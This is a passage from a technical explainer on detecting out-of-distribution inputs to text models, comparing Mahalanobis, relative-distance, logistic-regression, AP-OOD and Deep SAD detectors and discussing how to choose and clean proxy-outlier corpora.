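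A weakness of the distance is that it sums contributions from all 1,024 dimensions, including those that don't help to recognize outliers. If BBC embeddings followed the Gaussian exactly, their distances would average 1,024, with a standard deviation of about 45. An outlier five standard deviations from the center in one direction, and ordinary in all the others, would have a distance only about 25 higher than a typical BBC article's.

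*A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021), which has the same first author, found this pattern in images. It used a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 images as outliers. In the 120 directions with the most variance, the outliers were farther from the center than CIFAR-100 images were. In the remaining directions, both kinds of image were about equally far from the center, and the sum of these distances masked much of the difference.

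### Subtracting the distance to a background

Their remedy was to subtract a second distance, measured from a background distribution with its own mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀:

RMD(z) = MD(z) − MD₀(z)

The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance to one distribution from the distance to another, so their contributions cancel in any direction where the two distributions agree. In a simulation where outliers differed from familiar data in only one direction, the subtraction raised the AUROC from 83% to 100%.

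The 2021 method needed no proxy outliers. Ren, Fort and colleagues fitted one Gaussian to each class and a background Gaussian to the whole training set, ignoring the labels. They then subtracted the distance to the background Gaussian from the distance to each class to get a relative distance. They tested it on text with CLINC150, the dataset of user requests. With embeddings from a pretrained BERT, the plain distance had an AUROC of 75.5% and the relative distance 92.0%. After they fine-tuned BERT on the task, the plain distance reached 97.9% and the relative distance 97.6%. They suggest that fine-tuning removes most of the features that familiar text and outliers share, so subtracting the background distance has little left to correct.

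A summarizer has no classes, so a background Gaussian fitted to all of its training articles would be identical to the in-distribution Gaussian, and the difference would be zero for every document. Ren and colleagues therefore fitted the background to 10,000 documents from C4.

To see what the C4 background adds, suppose that embeddings are one-dimensional, that in-distribution embeddings have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that C4 embeddings have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 3.

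| Position of the new text | Squared distance to in-distribution text | Squared distance to background | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 2.0 |
| −1.5 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0 |
| −10 | 100 | 18.8 | 81.2 |

The points at 1.5 and −1.5 are equally far from the in-distribution mean, so the plain distance cannot distinguish them. The relative distance is higher at 1.5 because that point lies on the side where web text is common. The lowest relative distance, −1.125, is at −0.375, so the text scored as most in-distribution is slightly to the left of the in-distribution mean, away from the background.

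Ren and colleagues interpret a negative score as relatively in-domain and a positive one as OOD. But the two sources are not equally likely at a score of 0, because the distances leave out the height of each bell curve. In the example, in-distribution text is three times as likely as background text at −1.5, where the score is 0, and still about 10% more likely at 1.5. The two are equally likely at a score of about 2.2. A threshold chosen on data is therefore more reliable than the sign of the score.

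### Logistic regression on the same embeddings

With one set of BBC embeddings and one set of C4 embeddings, a builder can also train an ordinary classifier to tell them apart. Ren and colleagues used logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the 1,024 numbers:

OOD score(z) = b₀ + b₁z₁ + … + b₁₀₂₄z₁₀₂₄

Training chooses the weights so that the sum is high for C4 and low for the BBC. The sum is the logarithm of the odds that the document comes from C4. (The paper calls this method "binary logits".)

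The two methods are closely related. If both sets really are Gaussian and equally large, Bayes' rule gives

log [ p / p(in-distribution | z) ] = ½ RMD(z) + constant

If the two covariance matrices are also the same, the squared terms cancel and leave a weighted sum, the form that logistic regression uses. In the one-dimensional example with both standard deviations set to 1, the relative distance becomes z² − (z − 3)² = 6z − 9, a straight line. Relative distance is more flexible than logistic regression because it can use a difference in spread as well as in position.

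The difference matters most for text that is unlike both sets. At −10, the straight line gives −69, so a detector of this kind would score the point as strongly in-distribution, although it is ten standard deviations from the in-distribution mean. The relative distance with the wider background is 81.2, which is clearly OOD. *Single-Model Attribution of Generative Models Through Final-Layer Inversion* (2023) notes more generally that logistic regression accepts an unbounded region, whereas anomaly detectors aim for a bounded one. Relative distance accepts a bounded region only if the background is wider than the in-distribution text in every direction.

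Logistic regression has the advantage of learning only 1,025 parameters, which it fits directly to separate the two sets. Each covariance matrix contains about 525,000 distinct numbers, and errors in estimating them affect the distance. Real embeddings may also not be Gaussian.

### Results on summarization

Ren and colleagues compared the three scores on five sources of outliers. CNN/Daily Mail and Newsroom contain news, Reddit TIFU contains personal stories, and ForumSum and SAMSum contain conversations. The table gives the AUROC for each.

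| Score | CNN/Daily Mail | Newsroom | Reddit TIFU | ForumSum | SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input, plain distance | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.977 | 0.995 |
| Input, relative distance | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Input, logistic regression | 0.997 | 0.959 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Output, plain distance | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 | 0.973 | 0.985 |
| Output, relative distance | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.998 |
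| Output, logistic regression | 0.989 | 0.982 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.997 |

The plain distance already detected stories and conversations almost perfectly, so the proxies helped mainly on news. Zhan and colleagues found the reverse in intent detection, where public sentences helped little with outliers close to the known classes. The difference is probably due to C4 containing a lot of American news, which makes some of the proxies near outliers for a BBC summarizer.

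Zhang and colleagues pretrained versions of PEGASUS on C4 and on HugeNews, a collection of 1.5 billion articles from news and news-like websites. C4 is out-of-distribution relative to the BBC articles used for fine-tuning, but the model had probably already learned to represent such text well. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the detectors would perform on a kind of text absent from the base model's pretraining data.

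Scores based on the output did better on CNN/Daily Mail for both distances. Ren and colleagues suggest that a bad summary, such as one that repeats itself, looks very different from the human-written summaries used to fit the in-distribution Gaussian. For the background, they used summaries of the C4 documents generated by PEGASUS, so they needed no human summaries of web pages. Any defects in the generated summaries made the background differ more from the in-distribution data.

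The result for the plain distance on outputs is less certain than the others. Hofmann and colleagues repeated the test on CNN/Daily Mail and got an AUROC of 0.627, compared with Ren and colleagues' 0.944. They appear to have fitted the Gaussian to generated rather than human-written summaries, which may explain the gap. The two teams got similar results for the relative distance on outputs (0.934 and 0.958) and for logistic regression on inputs (0.995 and 0.997).

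### Ranking near and far outliers

Logistic regression was the best of the three at separating BBC articles from everything else, but its scores for near outliers (other news) and far outliers (stories and conversations) largely overlapped. It is trained to use any feature that identifies a BBC article, and a CNN article may lack such a feature as completely as a chat log does. The relative distance placed other news between the BBC articles and the stories and conversations.

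The ranking matters because the summarizer still summarizes near outliers fairly well. Ren and colleagues paid crowd workers to rate summaries of 100 documents from each of four sources on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.49 for the BBC, 3.12 for CNN/Daily Mail, 2.25 for Reddit and 1.88 for SAMSum. Rejecting every CNN/Daily Mail article would therefore discard many usable summaries.

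Kendall's τ measures how well each score predicted these ratings by comparing two rankings pair by pair. It is 1 if the rankings agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated. Across all four sources, τ was 0.385 for the relative distance on outputs and 0.213 for logistic regression. It was 0.300 for perplexity, which had done badly at detecting outliers.

The C4 background doesn't explain this, since the plain distance on outputs, which uses no proxies, scored 0.384. Proxies helped the detector recognize text from a different publisher but barely helped it predict bad summaries.

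Among BBC articles alone, however, perplexity had a τ of 0.256 and the relative distance only 0.053. Distance indicates how unfamiliar the source is, while perplexity is a better indicator of how well the model did on an individual familiar document. Ren and colleagues combined the two scores by adding each document's percentile ranks, which raised τ across all sources to 0.415.

They then used the combined score to decide which summaries to withhold. The system withheld summaries of Reddit stories and SAMSum conversations first, and kept nearly all those of BBC and CNN articles until it had withheld about 30% of the total. For some of the CNN articles with the worst scores, the model had written "All images are copyrighted".

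### Attention pooling in place of averaging

An average can hide an unusual passage in an otherwise ordinary document. Ren and colleagues could partly locate such passages by removing one sentence at a time and recomputing the score. In a news article with embedded tweets, removing the tweets made the article score as more in-distribution.

Averaging can also remove the difference between in-distribution documents and outliers. In a toy example from Hofmann and colleagues, every document has two tokens, and each token is a pair of numbers. In-distribution documents have one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while outliers have one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds of document have averages near (0, 0), so no detector that uses only the averages can separate them.

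Their method, AP-OOD (February 2026), replaces the average with attention pooling. It builds on the fact that the Mahalanobis distance can be written as a sum over directions:

MD(z) = Σⱼ (wⱼᵀz − wⱼᵀμ)²

Each term measures how far the document's average lies along a direction wⱼ and compares this with the average for the corpus. AP-OOD keeps the sum of squares but learns the directions. For each direction w, it also replaces the plain average with a weighted one, in which the weight of token i is

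aᵢ = exp(β hᵢᵀw) / Σₖ exp(β hₖᵀw)

Tokens that point in the direction w get more weight, and β sets how much more. At β = 0, the method reduces to averaging, while a large β puts nearly all the weight on one token. AP-OOD pools all the tokens in the training corpus in the same way to get the reference value, and the OOD score d² is the sum of the squared differences.

In the toy example with w = (1, 1) and β = 1, the tokens of an in-distribution document have projections hᵢᵀw of 2 and −2. Their weights are about 0.982 and 0.018, so the pooled value is about 1.93. Both tokens of an outlier have projections of 0, so its pooled value is 0. The reference value for the corpus is also about 1.93, so d² is about 0 for in-distribution documents and 3.7 for outliers.

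Without proxies, AP-OOD learns its directions by minimizing

loss = mean of d² over in-distribution documents − Σⱼ log ‖wⱼ‖²

The first term makes in-distribution documents score close to the corpus value. Alone, it would have a useless solution in which every wⱼ, and therefore every distance, is zero. The second term prevents this because it grows without limit as a direction shrinks toward zero. The full method can use several vectors per direction, but in the main experiments Hofmann and colleagues limited it to the size of a covariance matrix, about a million numbers for PEGASUS.

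They trained it on 100,000 BBC articles and tested it on all of Ren and colleagues' outlier sources except ForumSum, which has been retracted. As before, their FPR95 measures missed outliers rather than false alarms. On inputs, the mean FPR95 over the four sources was 4.67% for AP-OOD and 39.69% for the Mahalanobis distance. On CNN/Daily Mail, the FPR95 was 12.88% and 92.16%, respectively.

AP-OOD achieved this without training on any outliers, although Hofmann and colleagues used C4 to help choose its settings. Setting β to 0 raised the mean FPR95 to 58.6%, so the improvement depended on the unequal weights. For β between 0.25 and 2, the mean FPR95 went from 4.0% to 18.2%, and on CNN/Daily Mail from 11% to 63%, so the method is more sensitive to β in this range than they suggest when they describe it as relatively insensitive.

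AP-OOD took about 6.6 milliseconds per batch, roughly 13 times as long as computing the Mahalanobis distance. That is less than a quarter of the encoder's time and a tiny fraction of the time needed to generate summaries.

### Adding proxies to AP-OOD, and Deep SAD

When proxies are available, AP-OOD treats exp(−d²) as the probability that a document is in-distribution and trains with the usual classification loss. For N in-distribution documents and N′ proxies, this is

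loss = [ Σ d² − λ Σ′ log(1 − exp(−d²)) ] / (N + N′)

where Σ runs over the in-distribution documents and Σ′ over the proxies. With λ = 1, a proxy at d² = 0.1 adds 2.35 to the bracket, and one at d² = 3 adds only 0.05. Training therefore concentrates on proxies that still look familiar. The loss no longer needs the term that keeps the directions from shrinking to zero, because a proxy at distance zero would have an infinite penalty.

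The approach comes from anomaly detection. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, proposed a method called Deep SAD, which trains a network φ to place normal examples close to a fixed center c and known anomalies far from it:

loss for a normal example = ‖φ(x) − c‖²

loss for a known anomaly = η / ‖φ(x′) − c‖²

where η sets the weight of the anomalies. At a squared distance of 0.5, an anomaly costs 2η, and at 4 it costs 0.25η. Ruff and colleagues also tried simply subtracting the squared distance, but this loss can fall forever and training diverged. Without known anomalies, the method reduces to an earlier one called Deep SVDD.

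They chose this design because they thought ordinary classifiers were unsuited to the problem. Classification relies on the members of a class resembling one another. This is reasonable for normal examples, but anomalies have nothing in common except being abnormal, so a classifier learns to recognize only anomalies similar to those in its training data. Deep SAD pushes anomalies away from the center without requiring them to end up in the same place.

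Ruff and colleagues tested Deep SAD on images and standard anomaly-detection datasets. *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2020) then replaced Deep SAD's inverse distance with a classification loss much like the one in AP-OOD, and reported that this significantly improved the results.

Hofmann and colleagues compared these methods on the PEGASUS embeddings, using 10,000 proxies from C4. The table gives the FPR95, again as the share of outliers accepted.

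| Detector | C4 proxies in training | CNN/Daily Mail, inputs | Newsroom, inputs | Mean of four sources, inputs | Mean of four sources, outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | none | 92.16% | 64.02% | 39.69% | 41.51% |
| Deep SVDD | none | 74.20% | 36.05% | 27.84% | 32.33% |
| AP-OOD | none | 12.88% | 5.78% | 4.67% | 16.26% |
| Relative distance | 10,000 | 62.60% | 28.41% | 22.75% | 8.72% |
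| Logistic regression | 10,000 | 1.81% | 2.04% | 0.97% | 1.92% |
| Deep SAD | 10,000 | 1.18% | 1.49% | 0.67% | 2.55% |
| AP-OOD | 10,000 | 0.05% | 0.39% | 0.11% | 0.73% |

With proxy outliers, AP-OOD's mean FPR95 on inputs fell from 4.67% to 0.11%. Hofmann and colleagues compare this with 0.97% for logistic regression, which they call the previous best, but Deep SAD did better in their own results, at 0.67%. AP-OOD misses between five and six fewer outliers per thousand than Deep SAD.

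The gap is larger between detectors that learned from proxies and those that did not. Logistic regression on plain averages, one of the simplest methods, did better with 10,000 web pages than AP-OOD did without any. Attention pooling matters much more to builders who have no suitable proxies than to those who do, for whom it is a refinement.

The relative distance is the exception, and even with the proxies it accepted 62.6% of CNN/Daily Mail articles. Its AUROC on them was better, at 81.4%, close to Ren and colleagues' figure, but many of these articles still scored within the range that covers 95% of BBC articles.

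These results showed neither the problem Ruff and colleagues raised with classifiers nor the problem of unbounded regions. Both concern outliers unlike anything in the proxy set, whereas the tests used English news, stories and chats, which a large web crawl covers reasonably well. In Hofmann and colleagues' translation tests, which used web sentences as proxies, every detector had far more trouble with some of the outlier sources.

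### The number of proxies

Collecting 10,000 proxy outliers is easy for English news but may be hard for a translation system whose source language has few speakers. Hofmann and colleagues therefore varied the number of C4 documents from zero to 10,000. AP-OOD had the highest AUROC at every number and improved with more documents.

On Reddit and SAMSum, every method except the relative distance was close to perfect with as few as eight proxies, but the plain Mahalanobis distance already accepted only 2.4% of Reddit stories and 0.2% of SAMSum conversations without any proxies. Using more than eight proxies helped mainly on the two news sources, where AP-OOD still made errors.

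Hofmann and colleagues tested the relative distance only with 1,024 proxies or more. The distance formula uses the inverse of the background covariance matrix, which doesn't exist with fewer proxies. In a plane, for example, two points always lie on a line and have no spread at right angles to it, so dividing by the spread in that direction means dividing by zero. In general, n points can have spread in at most n − 1 directions around their mean. PEGASUS embeddings have 1,024 dimensions, so the strict minimum is 1,025 proxies.

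The estimate is still unreliable when the number of documents is somewhat above this minimum. Some directions will show very little spread by chance, and inverting the matrix turns these small numbers into very large ones. A common remedy is to add a small constant to the diagonal of the matrix, which makes it invertible for any number of documents, but the constant has to be chosen. Logistic regression, Deep SAD and AP-OOD never invert a background covariance matrix, so they can use even a handful of proxies. All the proxies in this comparison came from C4, so only their number varied.

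## Choosing and cleaning the proxy corpus

Experiments on text provide only limited evidence about how to choose a proxy corpus. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, for which researchers have compared many more kinds of proxies.

### Two comparisons on text

Hendrycks and colleagues tried Project Gutenberg's old books in place of WikiText-2's encyclopedia articles for their film-review classifier, trained on SST. The average AUROC was 90.1% with Gutenberg and 89.3% with WikiText-2. (A stray mean of 90.07% in the paper's appendix may come from the Gutenberg run, since it rounds to the same figure. If so, the FPR90 printed beside it, 25.3%, compares with 27.3% for WikiText-2.) They concluded that corpora with very different statistics can perform similarly. But neither corpus contains many customer reviews, so the comparison doesn't show how a corpus of opinions would have performed.

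Ren and colleagues wanted the background for their English-French translation model to be as general as possible. They compared two corpora, fitting the detectors first with ParaCrawl and then with C4 documents split into sentences. The table gives the AUROC of the input-based scores.

| Outlier source | Relative distance, ParaCrawl | Relative distance, C4 | Logistic regression, ParaCrawl | Logistic regression, C4 |
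|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, 2014 | 0.798 | 0.833 | 0.864 | 0.848 |
| News discussions, development set | 0.866 | 0.916 | 0.904 | 0.916 |
| News discussions, test set | 0.863 | 0.911 | 0.904 | 0.916 |
| Law | 0.389 | 0.269 | 0.485 | 0.285 |
| Medical | 0.840 | 0.811 | 0.813 | 0.808 |
| Koran | 0.957 | 0.954 | 0.963 | 0.944 |
| Information technology | 0.959 | 0.924 | 0.928 | 0.918 |
| Subtitles | 0.969 | 0.985 | 0.950 | 0.987 |
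| Reddit comments | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.963 | 0.976 |

On average, the relative distance scored 0.843 with ParaCrawl and 0.840 with C4, while logistic regression scored 0.864 with ParaCrawl and 0.844 with C4. Ren and colleagues concluded that the method is robust to the choice of background corpus.

The exception is law. Its AUROC was already below 0.5, so legal sentences tended to look more in-distribution than held-out sentences from the training source, and C4 lowered it by another 12 to 20 points. This did little harm because the model translated legal text better than text from any other source. But a new background can change the result for one source a lot while barely changing the average, so a builder who cares about a particular kind of outlier should check that kind separately.

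### Realism and diversity

The easiest proxies to make are damaged copies of the training data. Hendrycks and colleagues made proxies by adding random noise to an image classifier's own training images. The classifier quickly memorized the noise pattern and detected new outliers no better than before. They take this and their weak results with generated images as evidence that proxies should be real data.

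That conclusion doesn't carry over easily to text. In Zhan and colleagues' tests with BERT, synthetic mixtures of two user requests were far better proxies than real sentences from reviews and Wikipedia-based questions. The noisy images may have failed mainly because they all differed from the training data in the same way.

More evidence supports diversity, and it also comes from image experiments. Hendrycks and colleagues used images from some of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 as proxy outliers for a CIFAR-10 classifier. They measured AUPR, which is about 17% for random guessing in their tests.

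| Proxies | Average AUPR |
|---|---|
| None | 59.2% |
| 10 classes of CIFAR-100 | 78.5% |
| 30 classes | 85.1% |
| 50 classes | 85.3% |
| 80 Million Tiny Images, a broad web collection | 90.5% |

Adding more CIFAR-100 classes beyond 50 barely helped. However, the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of diversity from that of size, because each added class also adds 500 training images.

Yao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)*, tested the number of proxy images separately from the number of classes they covered. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-100 and took proxies from a low-resolution version of ImageNet, a photo collection with 1,000 classes. Detection remained fairly stable when they cut the number of images to 10% but kept all the classes. It became significantly worse when they then reduced the classes to 100 without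 changing the number of images further.

### The diversity theorem

Yao and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for diversity. They treat a detector as a rule that labels every input as either in-distribution or an outlier. Several rules may be equally good on the training data and still disagree about outliers that the proxies don't cover. Their bound on the error in use has this form:

error in use ≤ training error + reducible error + distribution-shift error + other terms

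The reducible error approaches zero as training succeeds. The other terms depend on the flexibility of the detector, the number of training examples and the errors of the best possible rules. Proxies affect the distribution-shift error:

distribution-shift error = max over h in H of P( h(x) ≠ h\*(x) )

H is the set of rules that do best on the training data, h\* is a rule that does best in deployment, and the probability is over the inputs seen in deployment. The term measures the worst rule that we cannot rule out using the training data.

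Suppose inputs lie on a line, with in-distribution text at 0 and real outliers at −5 and 5. Half of the inputs in use are in-distribution, and a quarter come from each group of outliers. The only candidate rules are "flag anything above 2" and "flag anything more than 2 away from 0". If all the proxies are at 5, both rules fit the training data perfectly, but the first misses every outlier at −5, so the distribution-shift error is 25%. Adding proxies at −5 eliminates the first rule, and the error falls to zero.

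The general proof uses the same idea. Adding new classes of proxies can remove rules from H but cannot add any, and the maximum over a subset of H cannot exceed the maximum over H. The bound therefore falls or stays the same.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- **One corpus contains the other.** Yao and colleagues call a set of proxies more diverse if it covers everything in the old set plus new classes. The theorem therefore favors Wikipedia plus C4 over Wikipedia alone, but it cannot compare Wikipedia with C4.
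- **All proxies are real outliers.** The proof assumes that no input is both in-distribution and a possible outlier. Text sources can overlap, and a web crawl may contain in-distribution text.
- **The detector is flexible enough.** Some rule must be best on the proxies and on all other outliers at once. Yao and colleagues justify this with a theorem that neural networks of a certain width can approximate any reasonable function. But such a flexible family also makes the complexity term large, so the bound may be too loose to say much about a particular network.

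Even when the assumptions hold, a smaller error bound does not guarantee a smaller error. For someone building a detector, the image experiment is stronger evidence than the theorem. Yao and colleagues also ran a text experiment with SST and WikiText-2, but it tested a way of mixing proxies and did not compare corpora of different breadth.

### Size

Size seems to matter much less once a corpus is diverse. Hendrycks and colleagues often used only about 1% of the 80 million images available, because they fine-tuned briefly. Detection was almost as good with just 50,000 images. *POEM* (2022), which selects the most useful images from a pool of proxies, also found that the size of the pool had little effect on its results.

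A larger collection can give worse results. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, by Wang, Vaze and Han, compared 300,000 random web images with YFCC-15M, a collection of 15 million photographs, and found that outlier exposure worked better with the smaller set.

They also used YFCC-15M to fine-tune CLIP, a model that relates images to text, and found no clear link between detection performance and how far the test outliers were from the proxies. Their explanation is that CLIP had learned from the same photographs during pretraining, so training it to treat them as outliers damaged its embeddings. The same could happen with language models, since many learned from Wikipedia and web crawls. Training a separate detector on a frozen model avoids the problem.

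For text, the best evidence on how large the proxy corpus should be comes from Hofmann and colleagues' experiment with the summarizer. A handful of C4 documents was enough to detect stories and conversations, while detection of news from other publishers improved with thousands. When the number of documents is limited, it is sensible to take a few from each of many websites rather than many from a few.

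### Closeness to the in-distribution text

Proxies do not have to resemble the real outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a house-number classifier with ordinary photographs as proxies, and it became better at recognizing emojis and other icons as outliers. When it was set to catch 95% of the icons, the share of house numbers it wrongly flagged fell from 11.4% to 0.3%.

Near outliers, which closely resemble the training data, are harder to detect, even with a very diverse proxy corpus. The same team trained a classifier on 365 kinds of scenes and used proxies from a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes. The proxies raised the AUROC from 66.6% to 91.4% for images of textures, but only from 61.5% to 63.1% for images of 69 other kinds of scenes.

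In an image experiment by Yao and colleagues, proxies close to the in-distribution data improved detection of near outliers but not far ones. They trained a classifier on 200 ImageNet classes and used the other 800 as proxies. At a threshold that accepted 95% of in-distribution images, outlier exposure reduced the share of near outliers accepted as in-distribution from 70.4% to 59.1%. The share of far outliers accepted hardly changed, from 54.5% to 55.0%.

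*Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) also recommends near outliers as proxies, after comparing generated images close to CIFAR-100 with two standard image datasets. But closeness alone is not enough. Hendrycks and colleagues found that a CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved when its proxies came from CIFAR-10, which contains similar photographs but has only ten classes.

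For text, C4 helped the BBC summarizer mainly in detecting news from other sources, which C4 contains plenty of. A good proxy corpus for a news model would therefore include news from other sources and many other kinds of text.

To measure closeness, a builder can use the overlap analysis with which Ren and colleagues separated near from far outliers. For sequences of one, two, three and four words, they computed the Jaccard similarity:

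J(A, B) = number of distinct sequences in both corpora / number in either corpus

The similarity score was the geometric mean of the four values. Held-out BBC articles scored 7.3% against the BBC training data, CNN and Daily Mail articles 6.2%, Reddit stories 2.8% and SAMSum conversations 1.2%. The samples should be of similar size, because a large corpus contains many sequences that a small one lacks, which lowers the score. The measure also ignores meaning, so it can miss a change of topic within the same style.

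### Matching the form, and shortcuts

A difference in formatting can spoil an otherwise suitable corpus. The standard release of WikiText-2, for example, puts at signs around hyphens and replaces rare words with a placeholder. Film reviews from another dataset don't have these marks, so a classifier trained on both can meet the outlier exposure objective by giving uniform probabilities whenever one of the marks appears.

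Once the classifier can recognize encyclopedia sentences by their marks, the added loss is close to its minimum and provides almost no gradient. Training then does little to make the classifier learn how encyclopedia sentences differ from film reviews in content. When it later receives a restaurant review without the marks, it labels the review as confidently as before. A feature like these marks is called a shortcut, because the model can use it to solve the training task without learning what the builder wanted.

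Hendrycks and colleagues reported that making the proxy text more similar to the in-distribution text improved detection significantly, though they gave no figures. For their classifiers, they removed low-quality WikiText-2 sentences with simple filters. For the character-level language model, they converted WikiText-2 to lowercase and dropped every character that doesn't occur in the Penn Treebank; otherwise, a single capital letter could have identified a proxy.

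They describe this conversion only for the character-level model, which detected outliers less well than the word-level model. Leftover differences in form might explain part of that gap, but the researchers did not test this.

A detector can also use text length as a shortcut, even when the language model is frozen. Averages of token vectors vary less for long documents than for short ones. If the vectors were independent, an average over 16 tokens would have √(512/16), or about 5.7, times the standard deviation of an average over 512. Real token vectors are not independent, but a detector fitted to whole BBC articles and single C4 sentences could still learn to recognize short texts. This is a good reason to use documents for a summarizer and sentences for a sentence-level translator, as Ren and colleagues did.

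Two simple checks can expose shortcuts before they do damage:

- **A surface classifier.** Train a logistic regression to separate the two corpora using only the length of each text and its counts of punctuation marks, capitals, digits and line breaks. An AUROC near 50% on held-out text means that these features reveal little. At 95%, a detector could do very well without using the words at all.
- **A format swap.** Convert some held-out in-distribution text to the format of the proxies, and some proxies to the in-distribution format. If the OOD scores follow the format rather than the content, the detector has learned a shortcut.

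The remedy is to process both corpora with the same code, sample proxies whose lengths match those of the in-distribution texts, and run the checks again. The checks need not always give an AUROC of exactly 50%. All the texts in TREC are questions, for example, so question marks are part of what makes them distinctive. But a detector that relies on question marks will accept questions on any topic, so some of the proxies should be questions too.

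### In-distribution text among the proxies

Making proxies more similar to in-distribution text increases the risk that some of them are in-distribution. A web crawl may contain BBC articles, or copies of them on other sites, and a detector for the BBC summarizer would learn to treat these as outliers.

In theory, this need not affect how a detector ranks texts. Let p(x) be the probability density of in-distribution text and r(x) that of clean proxies. If a share c of the proxies is a random sample of in-distribution text, the density of the mixed corpus is

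q(x) = (1 − c) r(x) + c p(x)

Dividing by p(x) gives

q(x) / p(x) = (1 − c) · r(x) / p(x) + c

An ideal detector that separates the two corpora ranks texts by this ratio. With c = 20%, clean ratios of 0.5, 1 and 10 become 0.6, 1 and 8.2. The order and the AUROC stay the same for any c below 100%, but a threshold on the ratio has to change. In this example, a cutoff of 10 becomes 8.2.

### Why contamination still does harm

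A real detector is trained on a finite sample. If 1,000 proxies have 20% contamination, 200 of them have the wrong label and only 800 are useful outlier examples. A flexible network may memorize some of those 200 and then flag similar texts.

Outlier exposure has a further problem, because it changes the model's confidence in its task. With unlimited data and a fully flexible classifier, the loss is lowest when

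output(k | x) = [ p(k | x) + λρ/K ] / (1 + λρ)

where p(k | x) is the true probability of class k for in-distribution text, ρ is the ratio q(x)/p(x), K is the number of classes and λ is the weight of the added loss. Consider a clearly positive film review that resembles none of the clean proxies. With two classes and λ = 1, its confidence is 100% without contamination, about 95% if a tenth of the proxies are in-distribution, and 83% if half are. The review still gets the right label, but a user who relies on the confidence will trust the classifier less than they should.

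Contamination can change the ranking too, because confidence also depends on how clear the label is. For example, a mixed film review might have a 70% probability of being positive and a clean ratio of 0, while an outlier has an apparently certain label and a clean ratio of 2. Without contamination, the review's confidence is 70% and the outlier's is 66.7%, so the outlier correctly gets the higher OOD score. With 20% contamination, the review's confidence falls to 66.7% and the outlier's rises to 67.9%, so the review gets the higher score. The argument that contamination preserves the ranking therefore applies to a detector that estimates the density ratio, but not fully to the maximum softmax probability.

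Contamination is worse when it is concentrated in one class. Suppose that a tenth of a news classifier's training data is about sport, and that match reports make up 5% of the proxies because many websites reprint them. For sport, the ratio becomes

q(x) / p(x) = 0.95 · r(x) / p(x) + 0.05 / 0.10

The last term is 0.5 for sport and zero for all other topics. An ordinary match report now has a ratio of at least 0.5, higher than that of an unusual political article whose clean ratio was 0.4. No single threshold can correct this, and an overall average may hide it, so a builder should check the false alarm rate for each class.

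### Measured effects of contamination

Fukuda and Aizawa (2024), in *Taylor Outlier Exposure*, measured the effect on image classifiers. They set aside half of the CIFAR training images and mixed them into 300,000 random web images in varying proportions. The table gives the average FPR95 over six sets of outliers. They don't state which class is positive, but papers using this benchmark usually report the share of outliers accepted when 95% of in-distribution images are accepted. The last two columns are for a modified loss they designed for contaminated proxies.

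| In-distribution share of proxies | Outlier exposure, CIFAR-10 | Outlier exposure, CIFAR-100 | Modified loss, CIFAR-10 | Modified loss, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.31% | 50.14% | 4.28% | 41.48% |
| 10% | 4.57% | 50.54% | 4.46% | 42.08% |
| 25% | 5.21% | 52.54% | 4.91% | 42.65% |
| 50% | 6.63% | 57.78% | 5.22% | 42.83% |
| 90% | 16.76% | 78.01% | 8.67% | 50.85% |
| 95% | 28.06% | 82.28% | 11.38% | 61.29% |

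Without proxies, the rates were 33.35% for CIFAR-10 and 74.67% for CIFAR-100. Contamination of 10% made almost no difference. On CIFAR-100, outlier exposure did worse than using no proxies only when contamination was very heavy.

Some of the harm at high contamination levels may come from a shortage of outliers rather than from the contamination itself, because each training batch had a fixed size and so included fewer clean proxies as contamination rose. The contaminating images came from the whole training set, not from one class. The results are reassuring for a text corpus with a few percent of in-distribution documents, provided those documents are spread across classes.

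Fukuda and Aizawa explain the harm by the size of the gradients. A trained classifier is usually very confident about in-distribution inputs, so the added loss pushes hardest on exactly the proxies that don't belong there. Their remedy uses the series

−log p = (1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …

and keeps only the first t terms. (The paper prints factorials in the denominators, but that series does not add up to −log p.) The shortened sum stays finite as p approaches zero, and its gradient fades when the classifier is nearly certain.

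The classifier labeled the railway sentence from Wikipedia as sport with a probability of 79%. With three classes and t = 30, the gradient on the sentence's top logit is 0.436, compared with 0.454 under ordinary outlier exposure. For a text with probabilities of 0.999, 0.0005 and 0.0005, the gradient falls from 0.666 under ordinary outlier exposure to about 0.01, so texts about which the classifier is certain have almost no effect on training.

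The loss treats such a text the same way whether it is contamination or an outlier that the classifier is badly wrong about, so it may weaken learning from hard examples, as Fukuda and Aizawa acknowledge. The best value of t also varied with the dataset and the level of contamination. The modified loss was 8.7 points better on CIFAR-100 even with clean proxies, so its advantage does not come only from handling contamination.

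### Filters

Removing in-distribution text by source is safer than using a model to identify it. Hendrycks and colleagues deleted every CIFAR image from their web collection and removed whole ImageNet classes where necessary. For the BBC summarizer, the equivalent would be to drop pages from the BBC's websites, and then any page that shares long word sequences with the training articles.

Cleaning won't catch every in-distribution example. *Beyond Clean Training Data* cites a finding that 59.5% of the images in Places, a common set of test outliers for ImageNet classifiers, were in-distribution. Different sources can contain the same kinds of content, and whether that counts as contamination depends on how the builder defines the distribution. A Wikipedia article about football is an outlier if only BBC text is in-distribution, but not if the detector is meant to accept anything about sport.

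A builder can look for the remaining cases by scoring the proxies with a first version of the detector and reading those that score as most familiar. Deleting all of them automatically would be a mistake, because they also include the near outliers that are most useful for training the detector.

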